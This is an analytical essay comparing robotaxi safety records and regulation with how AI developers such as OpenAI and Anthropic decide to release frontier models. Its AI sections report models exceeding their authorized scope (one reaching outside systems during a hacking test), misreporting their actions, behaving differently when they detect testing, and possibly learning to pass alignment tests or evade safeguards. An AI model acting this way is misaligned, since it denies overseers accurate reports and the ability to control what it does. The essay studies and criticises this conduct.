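Tesla's driverless record is still too short to show whether the company moved too fast, but commentators have already drawn lessons from the robotaxi industry as a whole. Some say Waymo won because it was careful. Others say people die in ordinary traffic while companies and regulators wait for better cars.

### Did Waymo win because it was careful?

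Three months after the Cruise crash, Lee (2024) told AI companies in *Slow-and-Steady Waymo Is Winning the Self-Driving Race* that "a little caution can pay off". In Lee's account, Waymo would build only a fully self-driving car, because its own tests had shown that people stop paying attention when a car does part of the driving. It moved slowly despite investors' complaints. Cruise began driving in San Francisco without a safety driver before Waymo did, and its chief executive promised exponential growth but left after the crash. Lee thought Google should remember this history when critics called it slower with AI than Microsoft and OpenAI.

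Meyer (2024), in *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business*, left open whether "superior safeguards or mere luck" had kept Waymo out of serious trouble. Waymo's record was then too short to rule out luck. Lee put its total at 7.1 million miles, while Cruise had driven about five million before its crash. If Waymo's cars had also had a crash that serious once every five million miles, the company would still have had a 24% chance of reaching 7.1 million without one. Luck is no longer a plausible explanation on city streets. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced about 54 such crashes, but it has had about three that caused a serious injury or death.

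But a company can be careful without being slow. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, about a year before Cruise carried its first passengers without a safety driver. Uber ATG never removed the safety driver, so by that measure it was the most cautious of the four. Waymo had also started in 2009, years before its rivals, so some of its apparent patience may reflect a head start.

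Waymo also had the money to move slowly. Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner told Meyer that other companies might rush to justify themselves to investors, while Google's profits gave Waymo "the comfort to take a somewhat cautious pace of growth". Apple had money and patience too, but it closed its self-driving project in February 2024, having never tested on public roads without safety drivers. Comparing only the companies that launched a robotaxi leaves out Apple, a slow company that failed.

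Waymo also uses different technology from Tesla, combining cameras with radar and lidar, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. Sensors can't explain why Waymo outlasted Cruise, though, because Cruise's cars also had lidar. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, a Waymo vice president told Axios that systems in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands could not meet the company's safety bar. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favor Waymo because of its head start.

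With only four companies, it is hard to separate these explanations. Even if chance alone had decided which company came out ahead, it would have been the most careful one a quarter of the time. Tesla, which has published much less about its release criteria than Waymo, is still growing, so the ranking could still change.

Waymo's later setbacks also make it harder to judge whether its caution worked. Lee's column was prompted by Waymo's plan to send cars with no safety driver onto Phoenix freeways, which Lee called "a fair reward" for its approach. Less than three years later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard".

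The four cases better support the narrower claim that one badly handled failure can ruin a robotaxi company. They don't show how much of Waymo's slowness was necessary.

### The RAND estimate

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND study of test mileage, and David Groves tried to calculate how waiting to deploy automated cars affects road deaths. Their model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), compares yearly deaths with and without the cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, they used it to compare letting consumers use the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

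The core of the calculation is simple:

lives saved in a year = deaths expected without the cars × share of miles the cars drive × how much safer they are.

In a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars that are 10% safer and do 5% of the driving would save 185 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, and what matters most is how soon a country has much safer cars doing most of its driving.

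RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Launch early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than humans | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

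Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saved more in the short term. The report estimated short-term savings of up to hundreds of thousands of lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve as they accumulate miles, so a large fleet in public use improves faster than a small test fleet. Kalra told AZPM, in *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* (2017), that most of the lives saved come from reaching the 90% level years sooner. But in the two scenarios above, adoption seems to matter more. A simplified version of the model, in which safety and self-driving cars' share of miles both rise linearly, gives about 780,000 lives saved by launching early and 400,000 by waiting.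 These totals are lower than RAND's because this version leaves out traffic growth, but the ratio is almost the same. About 70% of the extra lives saved by launching early are saved after 2040, when the cars in the two scenarios are equally safe and differ only in how many people use them.

These are scenarios, not forecasts, because users of the model supply the rates of adoption and improvement. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for building scenarios, describes the forces involved as "deeply uncertain". RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company and said that this had not influenced the work.

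### What the estimate leaves out

A company can't use "10% safer than human drivers" as a release threshold for deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a car is 20% safer would take 11 billion miles, and showing 10% would take several times that. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) later wrote that there was no standard way even to define the safety of an automated vehicle. A company that thinks its cars are slightly better than human drivers could easily be releasing slightly worse ones.

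That mistake has surprisingly little effect on the model's results. If the cars in the simplified version start out 10% more dangerous than humans but still become 90% safer by 2035, total lives saved fall by less than 1%. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already suggested that releasing cars "not quite" as safe as human drivers might save more lives overall, despite more crashes at first.

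Many of the people killed as a result of early deployment would be pedestrians and other drivers who never chose to ride in the cars. The model counts all deaths equally, so a pedestrian killed in 2021 cancels out a driver saved in 2060. Some people will accept this because human drivers also kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. It is much harder to accept when the company could have found the fault with a few weeks of testing.

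A bad crash could also turn the public against all driverless cars. Kalra thought such a backlash might cause the greatest loss of life, and concluded that the right safety threshold for release probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. In the simplified version, each year of delay for the whole industry leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070, and a crash that set the industry back five years would cause five times as many. An extra year of testing would therefore save lives overall if it cut the chance of such a setback by more than 20 percentage points.

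So far, the backlash has been milder than Kalra feared. According to Meyer, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024, seven months after the Cruise crash. The worst failures mainly hurt the companies responsible for them, at least while a competitor had a good record.

Waymo's results also weaken the study's assumption that cars are unlikely to improve quickly without widespread use. If they could, according to the study, waiting might do little harm. On the streets where it operates, Waymo has reached 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, with a fleet that does less than 0.01% of American driving. It is still unclear how its cars compare on deaths and on freeways, but a company evidently doesn't need to deploy mediocre cars widely to make them good.

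Slow adoption after that point could still mean many avoidable deaths. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that autonomous vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives a year and that people resist the cars because they imagine themselves to be above-average drivers. Saving that many lives is plausible only if the cars do most of the country's driving and perform as well everywhere as Waymo's do in its chosen cities.

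### Speculative fears or missing rules?

In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, argue that delaying AI can do harm, as they say it did with driverless cars. In 2017, Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal framework for automated vehicles and overridden some state rules. Safety groups warned that the public would become "crash test dummies", and neither bill passed. More than 278,000 people died on US roads from 2018 to 2024. Thierer and Frazier accept that they can't blame opponents of the bills for all those deaths, but they say excessive caution creates an "invisible graveyard". They want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to guide policy, and want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train,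 evaluate and launch leading AI models.

The argument is weak as an account of 2017. No company then had clear evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers, though Thierer and Frazier write that Congress ignored such evidence. Uber's safety drivers were taking over about once a mile in March 2017, and Waymo could report only 65,000 miles without a safety driver when it launched in October 2020. Cars that eliminated 90% of fatal crashes would have had to drive about 250 billion miles, roughly 900 times Waymo's total through June 2026, to prevent even 1% of the 278,000 deaths. No federal law could have produced a fleet that large. Enthusiasts had been wrong about the timing for years. The Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* cites a Washington, D.C., council member who proposed a mileage fee for automated vehicles in 2012, expecting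 them to be everywhere soon.

Some of the fears also concerned real dangers. The R Street Institute's *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake* (2018), published on March 3, criticized a writer who wanted to slow the deployment of driverless cars because of California's data on human takeovers. The think tank had good reason to say the data were too limited to support much. Fifteen days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, which collected no such data.

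Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, drew a different lesson in IEEE Spectrum in 2023, before the Cruise crash. Advocates of driverless cars often say that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, as RAND did in presenting its estimate. Cummings replied that the driver's mistake is usually the last event in a chain, and that automation moves human error into the software. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car hit an articulated bus because its software estimated the position of the bus's rear from the length of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data. Cummings predicted that without regulation and clear standards, companies would cut corners to get to market quickly.

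Waymo's crash record is evidence against the idea that software errors will replace human ones at the same rate. Cummings was more convincing about how companies behave. Uber had removed the second employee from each test car so it could run more cars, and Cruise kept its fleet running after learning that one of its cars had dragged a woman.

Cummings also called it "irresponsible" to demand a ban or even a pause on AI, so the disagreement with Thierer and Frazier is mainly about who should have to produce evidence, and when. Thierer and Frazier would generally let companies release a system and then regulate based on the results. Cummings would have agencies set limits and issue permits before release. The robotaxi cases support Cummings's approach for a system with no record of its own, since the results of Uber's tests included a death. Once a system has a large record, and a regulator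 keeps restricting it without saying what further evidence would be enough, the cases favor Thierer and Frazier.

### Which delays taught anyone anything?

Waiting helps when somebody uses the time to find or fix a fault. Uber did both during its nine-month halt in 2018, when its engineers fixed the software and its managers began monitoring the safety drivers.

Halving Cruise's fleet in August 2023 exposed fewer people to the software but didn't require anyone to test it. The delay that one California commissioner had proposed that month probably wouldn't have revealed the fault either. It would have delayed charging fares, but Cruise could have kept giving free driverless rides.

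Waymo waited nearly two years between announcing driverless freeway trips in Phoenix and offering freeway rides to the public. Even so, its cars were entering closed lanes within five months of the launch. A few nights of testing with staged closures could have revealed this problem, which two more years of ordinary freeway driving might not have. Waymo suspended freeway rides for two months in mid-2026 and produced new software during that time, but its cars were still entering closed lanes in the fall.

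The current ban could be more informative. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists aboard. Tesla's seven months with safety monitors in Austin could have been as informative if the company studied every intervention.

Restricting only the driving in which a fault appears also limits the harm from waiting. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers the complaint that robotaxis make mistakes no human would, such as driving into floodwater, by asking whether those mistakes are more common than the human mistakes they avoid. That is the right question for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all. At Waymo's mid-2026 mileage and crash rates, stopping the whole fleet for a month would lead to about 50 additional injury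 crashes, roughly three of them serious, if human drivers covered the same miles. The true figure would be lower, because robotaxis drive many of their miles empty. Nobody can do the same calculation for the freeway ban, because Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways.

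## How do AI developers decide whether to release a frontier model?

Robotaxi companies can eventually use crash records to compare their cars with human drivers. AI developers can't use this method for the harms that worry them most, such as biological attacks, because they would have to let many occur before they could calculate a rate. They instead test what a model can do and then decide how much protection its abilities require.

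Developers describe this process in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The frameworks cover severe harms, such as weapons development, major cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Developers handle everyday failures, such as bad medical advice, separately.

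### From a test result to a release

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

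The 2026 release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the order of these steps. OpenAI first tested how well the unreleased model could hack. On August 7, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For hacking, Critical means roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI responded before it had proof that Astra could do this, which is the cautious way to use a threshold because an inconclusive test leads to more protection.

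OpenAI then paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes tighter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. The company also added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. To protect against outside misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and had people inside and outside the company look for ones that worked.

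Developers publish the results of this work, usually in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess its models, including some it hasn't released, as of a given date.

On September 3, OpenAI announced a staged release of Astra. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Less than four weeks earlier, it had said it couldn't rule out Critical ability, its highest threshold. Reaching that threshold therefore changed the conditions of Astra's release but didn't prevent it.

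After launch, the developer monitors how people use the model. Google DeepMind has said it also keeps reviewing its safeguards and its argument that they are adequate.

### Who decides?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

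Google DeepMind requires a safety case for models that reach its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would make such a model generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approved the safety case. On paper, this lets the reviewers veto a general release, but the announcement doesn't identify them. In April, the company added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that section thin and objected that the company still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

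Anthropic's policy long gave the release decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. These powers affect the evidence behind a decision but don't include a vote on each release.

At all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to sell it. Waymo's procedure for approving new software has the same weakness, though Waymo has described each group's role in more detail.

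### Can a company move its own threshold?

Waymo sets its targets before there is a version to judge, whereas AI developers have revised their frameworks much closer to important decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI was writing a new version of its framework while preparing to release its first Critical model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, a week before the assessment date of the company's next risk report. In that report, Anthropic disclosed that it had updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

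A late change can be reasonable. OpenAI was tightening its controls, and a developer may discover that a threshold was too vague for anyone to tell when a model had crossed it. But a company under pressure to launch can also loosen a threshold and call the change a clarification. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, which at least lets outsiders compare the versions.

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that holding back protects the public less if the same ability is already available elsewhere. But if several companies adopt the same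 rule, the least careful one can lower the standard for the rest.

Anthropic made the largest change in early 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. The original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The new one relies more on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. GovAI thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had based important decisions on, and that the new policy was designed around flexibility.

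GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep gives false reassurance. But outsiders can catch a company breaking a fixed rule more easily than one breaking a policy of weighing everything and explaining the result, so the change made good explanations more important.

### The model can't, or the safeguards won't let it

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't do the harm in question. If a model can't help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, it matters much less whether its filters work or whether somebody steals it.

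How convincing this is depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task 300 times in a row. By the 3/r rule, its success rate is probably below 1%. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 22% chance of failing all 300 tests, yet a user who makes 500 attempts with it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real users may also have better tools or prompts than the testers did. But many of them couldn't recognize a correct answer, so the calculation overstates the danger for tasks where mistakes are hard to spot.

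A model may also perform differently because it detects that it is being tested. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed this "evaluation awareness" as a limitation of its assessment and acknowledged that it might be more common than the company believed.

The argument that a model is unable to cause a particular harm also may not hold for its successor, which may pass in fall a test that the earlier model failed in spring. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using classifiers to detect and block them, monitoring accounts, and restricting who gets access.

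Developers usually combine several safeguards, but the combination is weaker if the safeguards fail on the same requests. If two classifiers each catch 95% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous request in 400 gets past both, compared with one in 20 if the same trick fools both. Testing each classifier separately would give the same results in either case, so testers need to attack the whole system at once.

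Safeguards also protect the public only while the developer controls the model, so the safety argument for a dangerous model includes preventing theft of its weights.

### Building a safety case

Google DeepMind's safety cases must show that severe risks from a model's capabilities "have been minimised to an acceptable level." In September 2025, the company extended this requirement to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Internal use matters because a developer's staff may give a model access to valuable computers and let it work on the next generation of models. In its August report, Anthropic judged that a misaligned model was less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through Anthropic's own use.

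The 186-page report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic worked out the misalignment argument most formally, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. It supplemented the arguments about inability and safeguards with the argument that its models are unlikely to have the goal of causing a catastrophe.

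| What Anthropic claimed in its argument about misalignment | How confident it was | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Its models lack strong abilities to cause harm undetected | Likely | Inability |
| No unknown, severe misalignment runs through the models' behavior generally | Very likely | Alignment |
| Safeguards would stop catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations | Likely | Safeguards |
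| Safeguards would stop catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that runs through the models' behavior | Somewhat likely | Safeguards |

As the table shows, the argument is weakest for a model that is misaligned throughout without anyone knowing. Anthropic had the least confidence in its safeguards in this case, where it would need them most. The conclusion that the risk was low therefore depended heavily on the claims that such a model was very unlikely to exist and probably couldn't do much undetected.

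Anthropic supported the claim about alignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, an examination of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. The variety of evidence helps, but earlier models are a good guide only if the new ones resemble them. Anthropic acknowledged that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

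In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questioned whether anyone could check arguments like this. Cotra wrote in September that companies weren't making structured, standardized claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, and that there was no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

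Anthropic's report is better structured than this criticism suggests, because it breaks a vague conclusion into claims that readers can dispute one at a time. But Cotra's point about measurement still applies to each claim. Readers need to know whether "very unlikely" means one chance in 20 or one in 10,000.

### What METR concluded

Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and weren't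 confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, a 2% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 40% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.04%. If the next model is far more capable and the 2% becomes 50%, the risk rises to 1%, which is 25 times as high, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. In practice, a more capable model would probably also be better at evading the safeguards, so the increase would be larger.

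METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

METR's doubt about the methods is more serious than its disagreement about the reason. If an assessment would probably have come out "low" whether the risk was low or high, the result isn't much evidence, and a release threshold based on it would rarely stop a release. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

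The October review was relatively lightweight. METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments. The published review was critical, which is evidence that Anthropic didn't abuse its veto, though a company with that right could still block a harsher one.

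METR had much more access to Anthropic's data when it studied the risk from automated AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to trigger preparations while there is still time to make them. It can't do this reliably if informed people still disagree, months later, about whether the same models had crossed it.

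METR published both reviews more than three months after the date of the models they covered. The reviews could influence the next decision, but they came too late to serve as a check on the use of those models.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. In late September it dropped the launch because the model fell short of company standards, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal (The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026)). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and whether it accurately reported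 its actions.

This is the best public evidence that a test result can stop a frontier release. OpenAI gave up the launch without a regulator ordering it to, even though the model was finished, a date was set and a competitor was close behind.

However, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of a set of alignment standards, while its published thresholds are mainly about capability. GPT-6 had reached the highest of those thresholds and still went on sale within a month. In 2026, at least, OpenAI treated dangerous capabilities as something it could manage with safeguards, but worse behavior as a reason not to launch.

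A developer that compares a model with its predecessor doesn't have to know exactly how much misbehavior is acceptable, only whether the new model is worse. But a model can misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor and still do more harm. If both exceed their authority in one task out of 10,000, and customers give the new one ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many violations. Waymo accounts for this by tying its targets for stalled cars to the size of its fleet.

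OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, that pass should count for less than the earlier failure. Engineers knew by then which tests had blocked a launch, and training a model until it passes can fix the underlying behavior or merely teach the model what the test looks like. Tests the engineers hadn't seen would help show which had happened.

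### Anthropic's delays

During a hacking test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models got into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped certain training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, until August 28 (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). In mid-August, shortly after OpenAI's pause began, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, Cotra noted, both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

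On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

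Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause had no fixed end and was a separate decision, though some news reports described it as a six-week delay to a release. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

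The pause on releases is the clearest case of a safeguard standard blocking a product. Anthropic evidently couldn't justify release by showing that these models lacked dangerous capabilities, found that its safeguards weren't good enough, and waited, as a safety framework should require. But Amodei's wording suggests that management set the standard by judging what stronger models need. The same is true of the training delay, where Anthropic had "recently decided" to require more alignment and security than it then had. Management raised its requirements shortly before a major step this time, but nothing in this method prevents it from lowering them before another.

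Amodei seems to accept that voluntary restraint isn't enough. In the same essay, he asked for legislation that could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The first version of Anthropic's own policy had promised something similar, but a company couldn't rewrite a law on its own.

Amodei called six weeks of delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. That is hard to dismiss as publicity. Investors weren't alarmed, and the company's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, though other news about Anthropic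 was also circulating.

It is harder to say how much the training delay improves safety, because it covers only the first stage of training for one model, and Anthropic could still improve its existing models in the meantime. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving its successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz still considered Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

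Even a six-week release delay can be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix its security, since stolen model weights can't be recalled. The benefit depends on what the company fixes, much as it did when Uber halted its road tests.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the training delay changed Anthropic's plans. When *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators from METR and other organizations now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and they could settle the question by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with how Anthropic used its computers afterward.

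## How do regulators find out about failures, and what can they do?

Regulators learn about many failures from the companies responsible for them. With robotaxis, they can often check the company's account, because a crash on a public street usually leaves witnesses, damage or a police report. An AI model can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, and its developer holds the records of what it did. The reporting rules for AI developers are also much newer. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027.

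### Which robotaxi failures reach NHTSA

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in 2025, a company must report a serious crash within five days if its automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline used to be one day, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the robotaxi struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

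The order applies on any public road, so it covers test cars as well as paid services. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a news story it hasn't verified. If the company doesn't yet know everything, it must file what it knows. If the crash is serious, it must also update the report later. Failing to report "timely, fully, or truthfully" can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, leaving one report incomplete for 30 days could cost about $836,000.

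NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. A company can ask it to withhold only the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. The description is often the most useful part, and Tesla kept all of its descriptions confidential until May 2026. NHTSA warns that one crash can appear more than once in the published data, and that companies have sometimes recorded driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

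The larger gap is that the order requires companies to report only crashes, defined as physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage or injury. If a robotaxi runs a red light, passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed lane but hits nothing, the company doesn't have to report it. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to hear about them some other way.

Recalls fill part of this gap. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA what is wrong, how it found out and what it will do. Most of the public detail about Waymo's cars entering closed freeway lanes comes from its recall reports. But a recall begins only when the company recognizes a defect, on its own or under pressure from NHTSA, and by then the same mistake may have happened many times. A software recall also may not take any cars off the road. Waymo had already updated every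 affected car when it filed its school bus recall, so the recall mainly put the fault and the fix on record.

### What California added in 2026

California's DMV now has several ways to learn about failures that don't end in a crash. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as ticketing the company, though the section of the rules on these notices sets no fine. The notice mainly serves to inform the DMV. The company must send it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was endangering people. An officer who didn't stop the car also sends the DMV a copy, so the department doesn't have to rely on the company.

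Companies must also report every quarter how far their cars drove and how often the cars became stranded. In 2023, San Francisco had to rely on complaints to count Cruise's stalled cars. The California DMV can also demand details of a particular incident, such as a car running a red light, if it receives a credible report from another agency or the public, or sees one online. A company that doesn't answer can lose its permit.

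These rules still don't cover some illegal maneuvers. For example, the deployment rules don't appear to require a report if a car enters a closed lane and nobody sees it. The rules allow the DMV to periodically ask each company for all incidents of a certain type, which could reduce this gap.

The state has also strengthened the evidence it collects before deployment. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case to explain how the company will use its cars and how it tests them. The explanation may cover the expected fleet size, the likely hazards and how the company tests for dangers that nobody has identified yet, but it doesn't have to. The company must also give examples of past safety incidents, explain how it handled them, and describe how it will investigate future ones and share information with the DMV. If Cruise had needed to write such a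 plan, it might have decided before October 2023 who would brief officials and what they would say, though having a plan wouldn't have ensured that anyone followed it.

The rules distinguish remote assistants, who advise a car, from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate it. Remote drivers need a DMV permit, a nearly clean driving record for the past three years and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten. Assistants need training and a valid driver's license, but the rules don't specify where the license must be issued. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in February that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines, according to Zhou.

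Remote drivers and remote assistants must both be able to stop a car and keep it stopped. In the Cruise crash, the remote staff connected after the dragging had begun, so this ability could at most have shortened it.

Within 30 seconds, emergency officials must be able to reach someone who understands the car's situation. They can also declare an exclusion zone around an emergency such as a fire, and the company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. The deadline covers only the order, so a stuck car may stay in the zone longer. Even so, this would be a large improvement on July 2023, when Cruise's remote staff took half an hour to direct a car away from a fire.

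### How California can restrict a robotaxi

In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The 2026 rules explicitly allow the department to order such a cut. It can also limit the areas, road types, weather or hours in which the cars drive, or require a person in the car. These powers let it deal with one fault without shutting down a whole service, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November.

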